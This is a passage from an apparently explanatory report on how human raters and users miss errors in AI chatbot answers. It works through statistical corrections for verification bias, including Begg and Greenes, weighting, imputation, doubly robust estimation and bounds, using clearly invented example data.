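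*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which evaluators judged dense answers with many references to be good, whether or not the references were credible, and missed factual errors.

OpenAI found missed errors in its own training data. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to critique answers, then ran it on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a human contractor had rated "flawless". When a critique identified a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique in front of them. In 24% of these cases, they said the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

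The 24% figure covers only answers in which the critic claimed to have found a problem. These were probably worse than average, so the figure does not measure how many of all the "flawless" answers contained serious errors. For the same reason, the gap between 24% and 6% exaggerates how much the critiques helped. CriticGPT also invented bugs more often than people did, and contractors might have believed some of them. No expert panel checked which ratings were right. Still, the critic found hundreds of apparent errors in approved answers, most of them outside programming, and the 6% figure suggests that another contractor working alone would have missed many of them.

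The same study tested contractors on code with inserted bugs. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about fifty minutes per review. Models still caught substantially more bugs. After reading the reviews, McAleese and colleagues attributed the contractors' worse performance mainly to the brevity of their reviews, then to their unfamiliarity with particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. The second reason is the one we would expect if people report fewer errors where they cannot check, but McAleese and colleagues ranked it by judgment and did not measure its effect.

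They also observed that bugs contractors had flagged in their ordinary work were typically easier to spot than the inserted ones, since a person had already caught them. For the same reason, a file of reported errors will usually lack the hardest ones, so a team that uses it to test reviewers will overestimate how many errors the reviewers catch.

### Errors that people could have caught

People can overlook errors even when they have the knowledge to recognize them. *JuICE* (2026) is a collection of cultural and linguistic mistakes in 1,050 AI answers about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Two people from the relevant country and two language models independently marked errors in each answer. Each person then judged the errors that the models and the other person had marked.

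People marked an average of 2.26 errors per answer on their own. When shown the models' proposals, they accepted about 84–93%, depending on the country, language and model. The final dataset has 7,470 errors, or about 7.1 per answer, and the models alone had marked more than half of them.

The gap was widest for answers in Bengali. People marked 2.92 errors per answer, while the models marked 9.47 and 6.57, and people accepted more than 90% of each model's proposals. The annotators were native speakers, so they could presumably have recognised most of these errors unaided. Perhaps they tired of marking errors when there were so many, or thought some too minor to mention. In American English, people marked more errors than either model.

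Some of the accepted proposals may not have been real errors. Each came with an explanation, and it is easier to agree with a plausible complaint than to defend a sentence against it. The annotators accepted a smaller share of the errors marked by each other, between 64% and 87%. The researchers did not include false proposals to measure how often people would accept them, so the 84–93% acceptance rate is an upper estimate of how often the models were right.

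The types of error people find also complicate the claim. *JuICE* distinguishes "thin" errors, such as a wrong fact or a spelling mistake, from "thick" ones that depend on local associations. For example, one AI-written story used the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace, although many Indonesians associate it with death and spirits. Thick errors are harder to look up, but they made up 46.5% of the errors that people found, against 39.1% and 24.0% for the two models. Someone who grew up in a place can recognise an error that a reference book would not settle. A company that asks only whether an answer has a source could therefore badly misjudge whether people can check it.

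### When difficulty produces more flags

Difficulty can also lead people to report errors that aren't there. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) paid 124 crowdworkers to compare 496 short AI-written hotel highlights with the hotel descriptions they were based on and mark anything "non-checkable", "misleading" or "incorrect". The workers marked 20% of the highlights as containing non-checkable content, 19% as misleading and 7% as incorrect.

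"Non-checkable" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in this subject. It means that the description doesn't contain the information, and a worker can confirm that by reading the whole description. The 20% counts claims that appear unsupported, and doesn't measure how many claims the workers were unable to check.

Domain experts reviewed 20 of the marked passages for each type of error and found that slightly over half contained no error. Such mistaken marks were more common with longer descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a piece of information marked it as an error, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the search function. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, so carelessness probably explains much of the mistaken marking.

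This result suggests that people who can't easily check a claim default to the verdict that fits their task. Crowdworkers paid to find unsupported claims mark the claim, while a chatbot user who wants an answer and has no reason to doubt it accepts it. In the equation, a difficult check can raise f as well as lower n, so the flag rate can move in either direction.

The hotel study can't show whether workers also missed more errors in the longer descriptions, because the experts reviewed only passages that somebody had marked. The biopsy data left out missed cancers because of the same gap in verification.

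### What users notice that models miss

Flags can be valuable even when they are incomplete. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether a language model improves an answer more when given the user's feedback on it. In 1,000 cases from real conversations, a large model resolved the user's complaint 89% of the time with the feedback and 70% without it. For a small model, the rates were 53% and 26%.

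They then took the cases in which only the version written with feedback had resolved the complaint, and asked a strong model to judge which version was better. The judge preferred the version that resolved the complaint in only 34% of cases for the large model's answers and 54% for the small model's. It often failed to recognise problems that users had pointed out, even when comparing a version that fixed the problem with one that did not.

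These results on real conversations are less certain than they look, because another model judged whether each complaint had been resolved, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human annotator's (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers also ran the test on answers with planted errors, where the kappa was 0.81. In that test, feedback raised the large model's success from 86.3% to 95.6% and the small model's from 42.7% to 77.9%. But a model that knew what the error was wrote the feedback, so these figures measure how much an accurate complaint helps, not how often users make one.

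This evidence counts strongly against discarding user feedback as noise or replacing it with a model's opinions. In *JuICE*, likewise, no model found more than 48% of the errors that people had identified. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues' evidence doesn't count against the claim that users miss errors, because they started from complaints that users had made, so their data contain no cases in which a user noticed nothing. Users' complaints could be accurate even if users miss most errors.

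### The missing comparison

None of these studies measures the sensitivity of ordinary users' feedback at several known levels of checkability.

| Study | Human verdicts | Independent evidence of errors | Comparison by checkability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues | Crowdworkers' error marks | The researchers' own annotations | Partial: kinds of error, and tone |
| *JuICE* | Native speakers' error marks | Models' proposals that people accepted | Partial: thin and thick errors |
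| Schmidtová and colleagues | Crowdworkers' error marks | Experts, for marked passages only | Partial: short and long descriptions |
| McAleese and colleagues | "Flawless" ratings | Second reviews, with and without critiques | None |
| *Is That Clear?* | Requests for changes | Planted faults | None |
| Yazan and colleagues | Choice of answer | Known correct answers | None |
| Liu and colleagues | Follow-up messages | None | None |
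| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Follow-up messages | Planted errors, or a model's verdict | None |

The evidence is strong enough to reject the inference that few flags mean few errors. Contractors approved answers with what appeared to be serious faults, participants failed to name most of the planted errors, and native speakers left out errors that they acknowledged once somebody pointed them out. Silence from users is even weaker evidence of few errors, because so few users give any feedback.

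Sensitivity plausibly falls as checking gets harder. The under-reporting of factual errors, the failed searches and the contractors' gaps in knowledge all fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that people put in little effort everywhere. Nobody yet knows how large the effect is or how to calculate the number of errors users missed from the difficulty of the subject, so any standard factor a company used to scale up its count of flags on tax answers would be a guess.

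The missing study would not have to be very large. To have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 40% at a 5% significance level, researchers would need about 100 wrong answers at each of two levels of checkability. If a fifth of the answers are wrong, they would have to verify about 500 randomly chosen answers per level. They would also have to ask people for verdicts instead of waiting for thumbs-down clicks, because if people rated 2% of answers, 100 wrong answers would get about two ratings.

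## Correcting error rates from a partly checked sample

Few companies have a random sample of verified answers from which to estimate how many errors their users miss. More often, reviewers have checked most of the flagged answers and a small share of the approved ones. An analyst can still get a fair estimate from these checks by working out how the reviewers chose what to check, as with the 500 patients in the first section. The arithmetic is short, but it is hard to decide which checked answers are similar enough to the unchecked ones to represent them.

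### Ten thousand invented answers

The figures in this example are invented. A company has a verdict on each of 10,000 chatbot answers, and its reviewers have verified 1,100 of them.

| Verdict | Answers | Verified | Found wrong | Found right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 800 | 600 | 200 |
| Approved | 9,000 | 300 | 30 | 270 |

Raters had flagged 600 of the 630 answers that reviewers found to be wrong, so sensitivity appears to be 95%. They had approved 270 of the 470 that reviewers found to be right, so specificity appears to be 57%. Both figures are misleading, because the reviewers checked 80% of the flagged answers but only about 3% of the approved ones.

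The Begg and Greenes correction starts from Bayes' rule. Let F be 1 if the rater flagged the answer and 0 if the rater approved it. As before, W is 1 if the answer is wrong and V is 1 if somebody verified it. Sensitivity is the probability of a flag given an error, and Bayes' rule expresses it through the probability of an error given each verdict:

P(F = 1 | W = 1) = P(W = 1 | F = 1) P(F = 1) / [P(W = 1 | F = 1) P(F = 1) + P(W = 1 | F = 0) P(F = 0)]

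The company knows the share of flags, P(F = 1), from all 10,000 answers. It doesn't know P(W = 1 | F), the error rate among all answers with a given verdict, because it knows W only for the verified ones. Begg and Greenes substitute the error rate among the verified answers with that verdict. A second use of Bayes' rule shows when this is legitimate:

P(W = 1 | F, V = 1) = P(W = 1 | F) × P(V = 1 | W = 1, F) / P(V = 1 | F)

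If wrong answers are checked at the same rate as other answers with the same verdict, the last two probabilities cancel and the two error rates are equal. This is the missing-at-random condition when the verdict is the only recorded variable.

Now let n₁ be the number of flagged answers, and let s₁ and r₁ be the numbers of verified flagged answers that were wrong and right. Let n₀, s₀ and r₀ be the same numbers for approved answers. Then

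sensitivity = [n₁s₁/(s₁ + r₁)] / [n₁s₁/(s₁ + r₁) + n₀s₀/(s₀ + r₀)]

Of the 1,000 flagged answers, an estimated 1,000 × 600/800 = 750 are wrong. Of the 9,000 approved answers, an estimated 9,000 × 30/300 = 900 are wrong. That makes 1,650 wrong answers, an error rate of 16.5%. Raters flagged 750 of these, so sensitivity is 45%. They approved 8,100 of the 8,350 right answers, so specificity is 97%.

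The correction does not change the share of flags that are justified (75%) or the share of approvals that are justified (90%). Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, explains that these shares are not biased because each is calculated only from answers given the same verdict. But de Groot and colleagues warn that the shares are biased too if anything besides the test result influenced who was verified.

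Corrections of this size also occur in real data. Alonzo describes 487 people with chest pain who had an ultrasound test for heart disease. Doctors verified 62.5% of the positive results and 6.9% of the negative ones, and the correction reduced the test's estimated sensitivity from 74% to 24%. The effect can be much smaller. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret (2022) estimated a needle test's sensitivity at 97% when they accepted either a tissue examination or later follow-up as proof of breast cancer. The estimate fell to 86% when they accepted only tissue examination and corrected for the patients who had not had one.

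### Splitting the answers by checkability

Suppose the company had also recorded whether each answer was checkable for the person who rated it. The same 10,000 answers then divide into four groups. The last column gives the estimated errors in each group, assuming the error rate among its verified answers holds for the whole group.

| Group | Answers | Verified | Found wrong | Estimated wrong in the group |
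|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable, flagged | 900 | 720 | 540 | 675 |
| Checkable, approved | 6,100 | 275 | 22 | 488 |
| Hard to check, flagged | 100 | 80 | 60 | 75 |
| Hard to check, approved | 2,900 | 25 | 8 | 928 |

These estimates give a very different picture of the raters.

| | Checkable | Hard to check | All answers, from the split | All answers, from the pooled correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
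| Flag rate | 12.9% | 3.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Error rate | 16.6% | 33.4% | 21.7% | 16.5% |
| Sensitivity | 58% | 7.5% | 35% | 45% |
| Specificity | 96% | 99% | 97% | 97% |

Raters flagged checkable answers almost four times as often, yet the hard ones were wrong twice as often.

The pooled correction failed because the 300 verified approvals were not representative of all 9,000. Hard answers made up 32% of all approvals but only 8% of the verified ones, perhaps because reviewers also preferred answers they could check quickly. Approvals of hard answers were wrong 32% of the time, and approvals of checkable answers 8% of the time. The verified approvals therefore had an error rate of 10%, compared with nearly 16% for all approvals. In terms of the condition above, reviewers had verified about 3.6% of the right approvals but only 2.1% of the wrong ones, which could happen without any reviewer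 knowing which answers were wrong.

The pooled estimate was biased only because hard and checkable approvals differed in both how often reviewers verified them and how often they were wrong. If either rate had been the same for both kinds, the estimate would have been right on average. A team should therefore split its data by features that plausibly affect both the chance of verification and the chance of error. Flagged answers did not bias the estimate here, because in both groups reviewers verified 80% of them and found 75% of those wrong.

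To fill in the second column of the table, the team needs a checkability label for all 10,000 answers, including the 8,900 that nobody verified. It should assign the labels by the same rule to every answer. If reviewers label an answer "hard" only after struggling to verify it, the unverified answers will have no comparable label.

Each further split also leaves fewer verified answers per group. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, extended the correction to three screening tests for prostate cancer, which gave eight combinations of results. Ten yes-or-no features and a verdict would give 2,048 groups, more than the company's 1,100 verified answers. In such cases, analysts use a regression model, which estimates the effect of each feature from all the verified answers together.

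### Weighting the verified answers

Inverse probability weighting addresses the same problem by weighting each verified answer by the inverse of its group's checking rate. Reviewers verified 720 of the 900 checkable flagged answers, or 80%, so each verified answer counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 answers. The hard flagged answers have the same weight. The weight is 6,100/275, or about 22.2, for checkable approvals and 2,900/25 = 116 for hard approvals.

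If πᵢ is the checking rate for answer i, the weighted estimate is

sensitivity = Σ FᵢVᵢWᵢ/πᵢ / Σ VᵢWᵢ/πᵢ

The 540 and 60 wrong flagged answers count as 675 and 75, and the 22 and 8 wrong approvals count as 488 and 928. These match the numbers in the table above, so the sensitivities are again 58% and 7.5%, and the error rates 16.6% and 33.4%. The two methods agree exactly because multiplying 22 errors by 6,100/275 gives the same result as multiplying 6,100 answers by 22/275. They can disagree once regression models replace the group counts, because one method then models which answers are wrong and the other models which answers are checked.

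Large weights make the result sensitive to a few errors. Each of the 8 errors among the hard approvals stands for 116 wrong answers. One more error would have raised the estimated error rate on hard answers from 33% to 37%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 30%. A common summary of this effect is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 211, so for estimating an overall rate, the 1,100 verified answers give roughly the same precision as 211 chosen at random.

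Some analysts cap the largest weights to steady the estimate, but this can bring the bias back. *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization* (2026) reports this effect for blood tests that doctors had ordered for only some patients. For one marker of heart damage, 8.0% of the measured results were positive. Weighting raised the estimate to 11.1%, but capping the most extreme 1% of weights at each end lowered it to 8.6%. In the invented data, capping every weight at 30 would make the 2,900 hard approvals count as 750. The estimate of overall sensitivity would rise from 35% to 51%, which is even further off than the pooled correction.

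### Filling in the missing results

Imputation keeps every answer and estimates the missing results. The simplest version calculates each answer's probability of being wrong from similar verified answers, then adds up the probabilities. With the four groups above, it reproduces the Begg and Greenes figures.

Multiple imputation goes further and creates many complete datasets:

1. Fit a model to the verified answers that predicts from the recorded features whether an answer is wrong.
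2. Draw a plausible set of coefficients for this model, because the fitted ones are uncertain.
3. Use them to calculate each unverified answer's probability of being wrong, then label the answer right or wrong at random with that probability.
4. Calculate sensitivity and specificity from the completed dataset, and repeat from step 2.

The final estimate is the average over all the datasets. The tutorial *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) follows a rule of thumb that sets the number of datasets equal to the percentage of missing results. By that rule, the invented data would need 89 datasets.

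The second step is easy to leave out, and the procedure Day and colleagues list doesn't include it. With the probability fixed at 32%, each dataset would have about 920 wrong answers among the 2,875 unverified hard approvals, and the count would seldom differ from that by more than 50. But the 25 verified answers are compatible with any count from about 500 to 1,500, so an analyst who never redraws the coefficients would report far too narrow an interval.

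The completed datasets are good for estimating rates, but each label in them depends partly on a random draw, so a company should not use the labels to decide which particular answers were wrong.

### Combining two models

Weighting gives a biased result if the model of the checking rate is wrong, and imputation if the model of errors is wrong. Doubly robust estimation uses both models and needs only one of them to be right. Let ρ be the predicted probability that an answer is wrong. For each answer, the analyst calculates

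ρ + V(W − ρ)/π

The value for an unverified answer is its prediction. For a verified answer, the analyst subtracts the prediction from the actual result, divides the difference by the checking rate, and adds that to the prediction. Sensitivity is the sum of these values over the flagged answers divided by their sum over all answers.

The example with 9,000 approvals shows how the second part corrects a mistake in the first. Suppose the error model ignores checkability and predicts that 10% of all approvals, or 900, are wrong. It predicts 27.5 errors among the verified checkable approvals, where reviewers found 22, and 2.5 among the verified hard ones, where they found 8. Multiplying these gaps by their weights of 22.2 and 116 subtracts 122 errors from the estimate and adds 638. The total is 1,416, the same as the estimate from the split.

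| Error model | Checking-rate model | Estimated wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Includes checkability | Includes checkability | 1,416 |
| Ignores checkability | Includes checkability | 1,416 |
| Includes checkability | Ignores checkability | 1,416 |
| Ignores checkability | Ignores checkability | 900 |

The last row shows the most likely mistake in practice, because a team that never recorded checkability can't include it in either model. In *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches*, which covers methods for estimating treatment effects, Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026) distinguish the requirement to measure all the relevant features from the requirement to specify the model correctly. Double robustness helps only with the requirement to specify the model correctly.

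### Choosing a method

The plain Begg and Greenes table is the best choice when there are only a few groups, each with a reasonable number of verified answers, because everyone can see which counts the result depends on. Weighting is better when the company set the checking rates itself, for example by verifying a random 5% of approvals, since it then knows the rates and doesn't have to model the errors.

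Multiple imputation suits data with many recorded features, or a team that wants to run other standard analyses on the completed datasets. It is less clear whether it is more accurate than the Begg and Greenes method. Alonzo recounts that two statisticians concluded in 2006 that imputation performed better, but that de Groot and colleagues later found computational errors in that work. Their own comparison found that the two methods gave similar results when the reasons for missing verification were simple, and that imputation did better when the reasons were complicated or unknown. Imputation can still use only recorded reasons, or recorded features closely related to them.

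Alonzo and a colleague recommended doubly robust estimation after showing that it stayed unbiased when only one of its two models was wrong. It seems a sensible default when a team needs regression models anyway and has enough verified answers to fit two. It also uses weights, so very low checking rates can make it unstable.

### Putting intervals around the estimates

For the Begg and Greenes estimate without further features, Arifin and Yusof give a formula. If Se is the estimated sensitivity and n the total number of answers, its standard error is

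Se(1 − Se) × √[n/(n₀n₁) + r₁/(s₁(s₁ + r₁)) + r₀/(s₀(s₀ + r₀))]

The square root alone is the standard error of the log odds of sensitivity. Calculating the interval on that scale and converting back keeps it between 0% and 100%. The 95% interval is 48% to 68% for checkable answers and 4% to 13% for hard ones, so the company can be confident that raters catch a smaller share of the hard errors than of the checkable ones.

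We are much less certain how common those errors are. Using a Wilson interval, which behaves better than the usual formula in small samples, the share of wrong answers among hard approvals could be between 17% and 52%. The error rate for all hard answers is then between roughly 19% and 52%, compared with 14% to 20% for checkable ones. About 85% of the uncertainty in the hard group's sensitivity, measured as variance on the log-odds scale, comes from its 25 verified approvals, so verifying more flags would barely reduce it.

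The interval around a corrected estimate accounts for chance but not for a failed assumption. The pooled correction had an interval of 37% to 54%, which excludes the 35% that the split correction gave on the same data.

Bootstrapping is usually easier than a formula for finding the confidence interval of a weighted or doubly robust estimate. The analyst draws many samples with replacement from the data, each the same size as the original, and repeats the whole calculation on each, including estimating the checking rates. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. If the same users rated many answers, the analyst should resample users instead of answers. El Chamieh and colleagues treated 1,820 tumours in 1,740 women as independent, which does little harm because so few of the women had more than one. But a few prolific raters could supply a large part of a company's flags, and treating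 those flags as independent would make the interval too narrow.

Multiple imputation uses Rubin's rules to calculate the total variance as U + (1 + 1/M)B, where U is the average variance within a completed dataset, B is the variance of the estimates between datasets, and M is the number of datasets. When few errors turn up, Day and colleagues combine these rules with Wilson intervals. They also use Firth's correction, a penalty that reduces the bias of logistic regression in small samples.

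*Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* (Broemeling, 2011) offers another option, a Bayesian calculation that gives each group's error rate a beta distribution based on the numbers of verified cases with and without the disease. For the hard approvals, the parameters would be 9 and 18 if all error rates are assumed equally likely at the start. The analyst draws an error rate for each group from its distribution, puts these rates into the Begg and Greenes formula, and repeats this thousands of times to get an interval for sensitivity.

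The choice of interval matters when few items are verified. *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) compared methods on a study of a light-based test for breast cancer, in which doctors had verified only 88 of 900 patients. The uncorrected sensitivity was 79%. The Begg and Greenes method and weighting both reduced it to 29%, but the interval was 13% to 45% for the first and 17% to 51% for the second.

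### Tests on simulated data

In real studies, nobody can check which corrected figure is right, because the disease status of unverified patients is unknown. Arifin and Yusof therefore simulated patients whose disease status they knew, in their 2022 paper and again in 2025. They verified 80% of positive test results and 40% of negative ones at random, so the missing-at-random condition held by design. They varied the test's accuracy and the share of patients with the disease (10% or 40%), and for each combination generated 500 datasets of 200 patients and 500 of 1,000.

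When the disease was common, the corrections worked well. With a true sensitivity of 60%, the uncorrected estimates averaged about 75%, while the Begg and Greenes method, weighting and multiple imputation all came within a percentage point of the true value. The Begg and Greenes method and weighting gave results identical to three decimal places in every setting, as expected from the arithmetic above.

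The results were worse when the sample was small and the disease was uncommon. The table shows the average estimates from the 2025 simulations when true sensitivity and specificity were both 90% and 10% of patients had the disease.

| Method | Average sensitivity, 200 patients | Average sensitivity, 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| All patients verified | 87.4% | 90.0% |
| Verified patients only, uncorrected | 90.5% | 94.8% |
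| Begg and Greenes | 83.0% | 90.1% |
| Inverse probability weighting | 83.0% | 90.1% |
| Multiple imputation | 77.7% | 88.7% |

With 200 patients, the uncorrected estimate looks best because its usual upward error happened to offset a downward one. Arifin and Yusof call this a "pseudo-good result".

Much of that downward error probably arises because Arifin and Yusof discarded any simulated dataset with an empty cell in its table of test results against disease. In this setting, a sample of 200 contains on average less than one verified case that the test missed, and about 45% of samples contain none. The Begg and Greenes method would estimate sensitivity at 100% for those samples. Adding them back raises the average estimate from 83% to about 91%, close to the true value. The discarding rule also explains why the estimates were too low even when all patients were verified.

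This is of little help to a company with one small sample. The company would either find no missed errors and estimate a sensitivity of 100%, or find one or two and get an estimate that is probably too low. Cronin and Vickers likewise concluded that the corrections are inadequate when there are few missed cases.

Multiple imputation did worse than the other corrections, and the discarded datasets don't explain why. Arifin and Yusof didn't expect this result and called for further study. One possible reason is that when a model predicts a rare event from very few cases, some of the redrawn coefficients produce very high probabilities, so imputation adds too many missed cases on average. Day and colleagues recommend multiple imputation partly because analysts can adapt it to uncommon conditions with Firth's correction. But they tested the adapted version on one real study, where the true answer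 was unknown, so the test can't show whether the correction fixes the problem.

The 2025 paper also introduced two methods that use the weights to draw full-sized datasets from the verified patients. These datasets make other analyses easier to run, but the methods' estimates generally varied more than those from the Begg and Greenes method. A company that only wants sensitivity and specificity has little reason to use them.

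### The two assumptions

All of these methods require two conditions. The first is that verification is missing at random within each group. The simulations guaranteed this, but real reviewers may not, and if it fails, the corrected figures can be wrong in either direction.

The second is positivity, which means that every group has some chance of verification. In practice, each group also needs enough verified answers to represent it. Day and colleagues' prostate study barely met this condition. Of the 221 men who were negative on all three tests, only one had a biopsy, which he was given because software had flagged a suspicious area on his scan. That biopsy evidently found no significant cancer, so the Begg and Greenes calculation estimated that none of the other 220 men had it. If the biopsy had found significant cancer, the calculation would have estimated that all 220 had it.

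Weighting at least makes a missing group easy to spot. If reviewers had verified none of the 2,900 hard approvals in the invented example, the weights would add up to 7,100 instead of 10,000. A regression model would still produce an estimate. Reviewers found 75% of flagged answers wrong among both checkable and hard answers, so a model with separate effects for verdict and checkability would estimate no effect of checkability. It would predict an error rate of 8% among hard approvals instead of 32%. The estimated error rate for all hard answers would be 10%, lower than for checkable ones, and the output might not show that this figure was an extrapolation. Teams should therefore count the verified answers in each group before they fit any model.

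A company that has verified only flagged answers can still compare how well two groups of raters catch errors. Broemeling considers two scans for lung cancer when doctors verify everyone with at least one positive result but nobody with two negatives. Neither scan's sensitivity can be estimated, because the total number of cancers is unknown. But both scans examined the same patients, so that total cancels out when one sensitivity is divided by the other. In the hypothetical data, one scan detected 26 cancers and the other 23, which makes the first about 1.13 times as sensitive. If accountants and ordinary users judged the same tax answers, and the company verified every answer that either group flagged, it could estimate how many times as many errors the accountants caught. It still wouldn't know how many errors both groups had missed.

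## When checking depends on whether the answer was right

The corrections described so far are unreliable when verification is missing not at random. This is probably the case with user feedback, because bad answers prompt more responses than good ones. It also happens when reviewers skip answers that look slow to check, if those answers are wrong more often and nobody records why they were skipped.

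### Two numbers and three unknowns

Consider the ratings on a single topic, and suppose for now that everyone who rates an answer judges it correctly. Let q be the share of answers that are right, a the chance that a user rates a right answer, and b the chance that a user rates a wrong one. Then

thumbs-up per answer = q × a

thumbs-down per answer = (1 − q) × b

The company can count both kinds of rating, but these two counts are not enough to determine the three unknowns q, a and b. If 1,000 answers received 20 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down, every row of this table fits the counts exactly.

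| Right answers (q) | Right answers that get a rating (a) | Wrong answers that get a rating (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2% | 30% |
| 50% | 4% | 6% |
| 40% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 20% | 3.3% |

Inverse probability weighting gives the 40% row. Users rated 50 of the 1,000 answers, so each rating counts as 20 answers, and the 20 thumbs-up count as 400 right answers. This estimate is correct only if a and b are equal, which is the missing-at-random condition for this topic. Without that condition, q is not *identified*, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it. More ratings would measure the 2% and 3% more precisely, but all four rows would still fit the data. Splitting the answers into more topics doesn't help by itself, because each topic adds three unknowns and only two measured numbers.

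### An experiment with simulated ratings

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback for Large Language Model Quality*, make this argument and test several ways around the problem. They took 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored every answer, and counted a score of 7 or more out of 10 as satisfactory. They used software to group the prompts into 18 topics and dropped the 9,768 answers it could not place, leaving 10,232. Of these, 62.5% were satisfactory.

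They then hid the scores and ran a simulation of users rating the answers. Depending on the topic, users rated between 2% and 12% of the satisfactory answers and were 1 to 10 times as likely to rate unsatisfactory ones. About 16.7% of all answers got a rating, well above the 0.5–5% that Morandi and Viswanathan give for real products. The table shows how close each method came to 62.5%.

| Assumption about who responds | Estimated quality | 95% interval |
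|---|---|---|
| None: raw share of positive ratings | 26.2% | – |
| Satisfied and dissatisfied users respond equally within a topic (inverse probability weighting) | 37.9% | – |
| The same, in a Bayesian model | 36.4% | 33.1–39.5% |
| Two response rates and one level of quality for all topics | 37.1% | 18.7–58.6% |
| Two response rates, the same in every topic, but quality varies | 84.7% | 83.2–86.0% |
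| Two response rates in each topic, with vague prior knowledge | 30.0% | 14.0–52.7% |
| Two response rates in each topic, with specific prior knowledge | 54.8% | 37.6–72.0% |

The 84.7% estimate shows that having enough equations does not guarantee an accurate answer. With 18 topics, that model has 36 observed numbers and only 20 main unknowns, so it can produce a definite estimate. But the simulated response rates differed between topics, so the estimate was 22 points too high, with a very narrow interval.

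Only the last model's interval contained the true value. Its prior knowledge was that users rate about 7% of satisfactory answers and are about 2.5 times as likely to rate unsatisfactory ones. A rough calculation that ignores differences between topics shows how much the estimate depends on these figures. About 4.4% of all answers got a thumbs-up, so if users rate 7% of satisfactory answers, 62% of answers must be satisfactory. Applying the factor of 2.5 to the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up gives 47% instead, and the model's estimate lies between the two. If the 7% had been 10%, the first calculation would have given 44%.

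The prior figures were also close to the simulation's settings, where the average rating rate for satisfactory answers was 7% and the typical factor was about 3. The experiment therefore shows that the method works when the company roughly knows how its users respond. When the simulated users responded equally to good and bad answers, weighting was off by 0.2 points and the informed model by 12.5. When dissatisfied users were up to 30 times as likely to respond, weighting was off by 31 points and the informed model by 13. In 50 repetitions of the main experiment, the informed model's interval always contained the true value, but it was typically 40 points wide, and its central estimate was too low in 45 of the repetitions.

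Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that companies set the priors from their own counts of ratings, assuming that about half of all answers are satisfactory. If 5% of answers get a thumbs-up, the company would assume that users rate 10% of satisfactory answers. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that this isn't circular because the priors are wide enough to allow for a different level of quality. But dividing 5% by 10% returns the assumed 50%, so the priors will pull the estimate towards 50% whatever the chatbot's quality. The company could set the priors more safely by directly measuring how often users respond to good and bad answers in a set whose quality it has verified.

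A model's fit to the ratings is a poor guide to whether its estimate is right. On a standard test of predictive fit, the informed model and the Bayesian model that assumed equal response scored almost the same, although their estimates were off by 8 and 26 points. The test clearly rejected the model that gave 84.7%, so it can expose some bad assumptions.

### Errors that nobody noticed

The simulated users never misjudged an answer, because every rating matched GPT-4's verdict. The experiment therefore covers dissatisfied users who respond too often but leaves out users who are satisfied with a wrong answer. These two biases work in opposite directions.

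Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong and users notice 50 of the errors. They rate 10% of the answers they think are wrong and 2% of those they think are right, which produces 5 thumbs-down and 19 thumbs-up. The raw share of positive ratings is 79%, close to the true 80%, because users miss most errors but are more likely to rate the ones they notice, and these two biases nearly cancel. An analyst who knew both response rates exactly would correct for them and conclude that 950 answers, or 95%, were right. This estimate is much worse than the raw one because the correction removes the bias in who rates but still counts the 150 unnoticed errors as right answers.

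Morandi and Viswanathan define quality as whether a person would find the answer satisfactory, and by that definition the 95% figure is correct. A company that wants to know how many answers are true has a fourth unknown, the share of errors that users notice, and it can't learn that from ratings alone.

### Bounds

An analyst who doesn't want to assume anything about the unverified answers can calculate the lowest and highest error rates that the data allow. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, write the overall rate in a form that makes this easy:

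error rate = m + u × d

Here m is the error rate among verified answers, u is the share of answers that nobody verified, and d is the error rate among unverified answers minus m. Missing at random means that d is zero. With no assumptions, d can take any value that keeps the unverified error rate between 0% and 100%. The economist Charles Manski developed these worst-case bounds.

In the invented example with 10,000 answers, reviewers had verified 25 of the 2,900 approvals of hard-to-check answers and found 8 wrong. Any number of the other 2,875 could be wrong, so the group contains between 8 and 2,883 errors, compared with the missing-at-random estimate of 928. Across all 10,000 answers, the error rate is between 6.3% and 95.3%, and the raters' sensitivity is between 6.4% and 96.4%.

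The bounds are this wide because their width equals the share of answers that nobody verified. To narrow them to 10 points for the hard approvals, reviewers would have to verify 2,610 of the 2,900. A random audit needs far fewer checks because randomly chosen answers can be treated as typical of the rest.

Even wide bounds can rule out some estimates. In 2003, Kosinski and Barnhart proposed plotting every combination of sensitivity and specificity that fits the data, and Alonzo applies their method to the 487 patients with chest pain. The counts allow any sensitivity from 10% to 83%. The uncorrected estimates were 74% sensitivity and 65% specificity, but no assignment of disease to the unverified patients can produce both. If sensitivity was 74%, specificity must have been at least 91%.

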